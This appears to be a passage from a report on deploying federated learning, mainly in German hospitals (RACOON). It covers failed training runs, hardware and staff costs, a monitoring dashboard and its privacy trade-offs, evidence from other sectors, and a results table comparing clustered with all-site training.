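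RACOON's hospitals had better equipment but still lost training runs, some because nightly backups interrupted them. Fast machines also sat idle while slower ones caught up. The researchers could not look at the scans, so they discovered some faulty annotations only because the model performed badly at certain sites. The most effective remedy was a version of the software that hospitals could install without an internet connection, and the least effective was long debugging sessions between software engineers and hospital IT staff.

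Hardware need not be the main expense. Bujotzek and colleagues cite a British project that developed a COVID-19 screening test on low-cost microcomputers. Communication between sites also seems manageable, since few of the people Kuo and colleagues interviewed named it as a major problem. This weakens one common argument for regional aggregators, that they reduce traffic to the centre, and a federation of six or nine sites has little traffic to reduce anyway.

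A regional group could save more by sharing staff. If system A's central IT department looks after four hospitals, one person who understands the training code can check it for all four. Four independent hospitals would each have to find such a person.

Routine monitoring can help prevent failed training runs, but it requires sites to share more information. *An Open-Source Monitoring Framework for Data Exploration and Progress Tracking* (Bujotzek, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that now covers all 38 German university hospitals. It shows each site's patient and scan counts, scanner manufacturers and free disk space. In a federated project with six hospitals, it revealed that several sites often ran out of storage, which made long training runs fail.

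The team keeps each study's dashboard separate because progress figures can reveal researchers' ideas. The figures may also show partners how few patients shaped a hospital's update, even if secure aggregation hides the update itself. For example, a site might report three patients for a study of a rare disease. Members should therefore decide who may read the dashboard as well as who may read the updates.

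### Public administration and factories

Public bodies already take part in federations, mostly through health care. One of the two hospital sites in the Nordic-Baltic network belongs to the county council of Östergötland in Sweden, and university hospitals in Germany are largely public. These members do the same work in different places, so their experience does not apply well to the departments of one city, which would need vertical federation.

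The police simulation and the energy companies' forecasting system discussed earlier show that engineers can design federated systems for these sectors, but neither provides deployment results or running costs to compare with the hospitals'.

Kuo and colleagues list the focus of their interviewees' organisations as healthcare, finance, machine-learning research or several sectors. Manufacturing and city administration are not separate categories, although platforms that serve several sectors may have customers in both. The study also found that companies and researchers share little information with each other. A manufacturer that trains a model across its own plants has no obvious reason to publish the result, so a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that factories do not use federated learning.

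The closest industrial evidence in the interviews concerns pharmaceutical companies. One platform employee saw growing momentum among them but few large success stories so far, and said the obstacles are more often organisational or contractual than technical. If factories face the same obstacles, plants that share an owner should find it easiest to start, because they need no agreement with a rival.

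### Groups inside working federations

RACOON, the Cancer AI Alliance and the Utrecht–Heidelberg project each combine updates in one place. Existing ties between organisations helped determine who joined, but did not lead to a layer of regional aggregators. RACOON is part of a network of German university hospitals, and the members of the Cancer AI Alliance all hold the same NCI designation. The three hospitals that tested *Fed-BioMed* belong to Unicancer, a French group of cancer centres. That test ran on the hospitals' real networks, but the organisers assigned each hospital one dataset for the test.

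A whole federation can therefore be an organisational cluster with no clusters inside it. This makes sense for three or four members, because splitting them would leave each group with only one or two updates to average.

The six German hospitals offer the closest thing to a comparison between clusters and a flat arrangement. Radiologists in Munich, Essen and Frankfurt outlined the abnormalities by hand. In Berlin, Cologne and Kiel, software drew the outlines and people corrected them, which left more small separate patches. The researchers trained a model for each group of three and another for all six. The table shows results after each hospital combined the shared model with its own, and its third column is the plain average of the two groups.

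| Measure | Drawn by hand | Drawn by software | Average of the two groups | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Surface match within 1 mm (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Largest distance between outlines, in mm (lower is better) | 127.9 | 128.0 | 128.0 | 136.5 |
| Volume error (lower is better) | 6.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10.1 |

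The distances are so large partly because a missed abnormality counts as 260 mm. On average, training in two groups did at least as well on every measure as training together, even though each group had only some of the data. The uncertainty is large, especially for the volume error, whose 95 per cent interval for all six hospitals runs from 0 to 36. Taken separately, neither group gained on every measure from the larger federation. The researchers conclude that adding sites at random can make a model worse.

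These were statistical clusters, and all the updates went to the same central server whichever way the hospitals trained, so the experiment tested accuracy without changing the hospitals' exposure to the server. The results also show that geography can be a poor guide to which data belong together. Essen and Cologne are in the same German state and about an hour apart, so grouping hospitals by region would have put them in one cluster. But their radiologists had prepared the scans differently, and the better partners for Essen were in Frankfurt and Munich.
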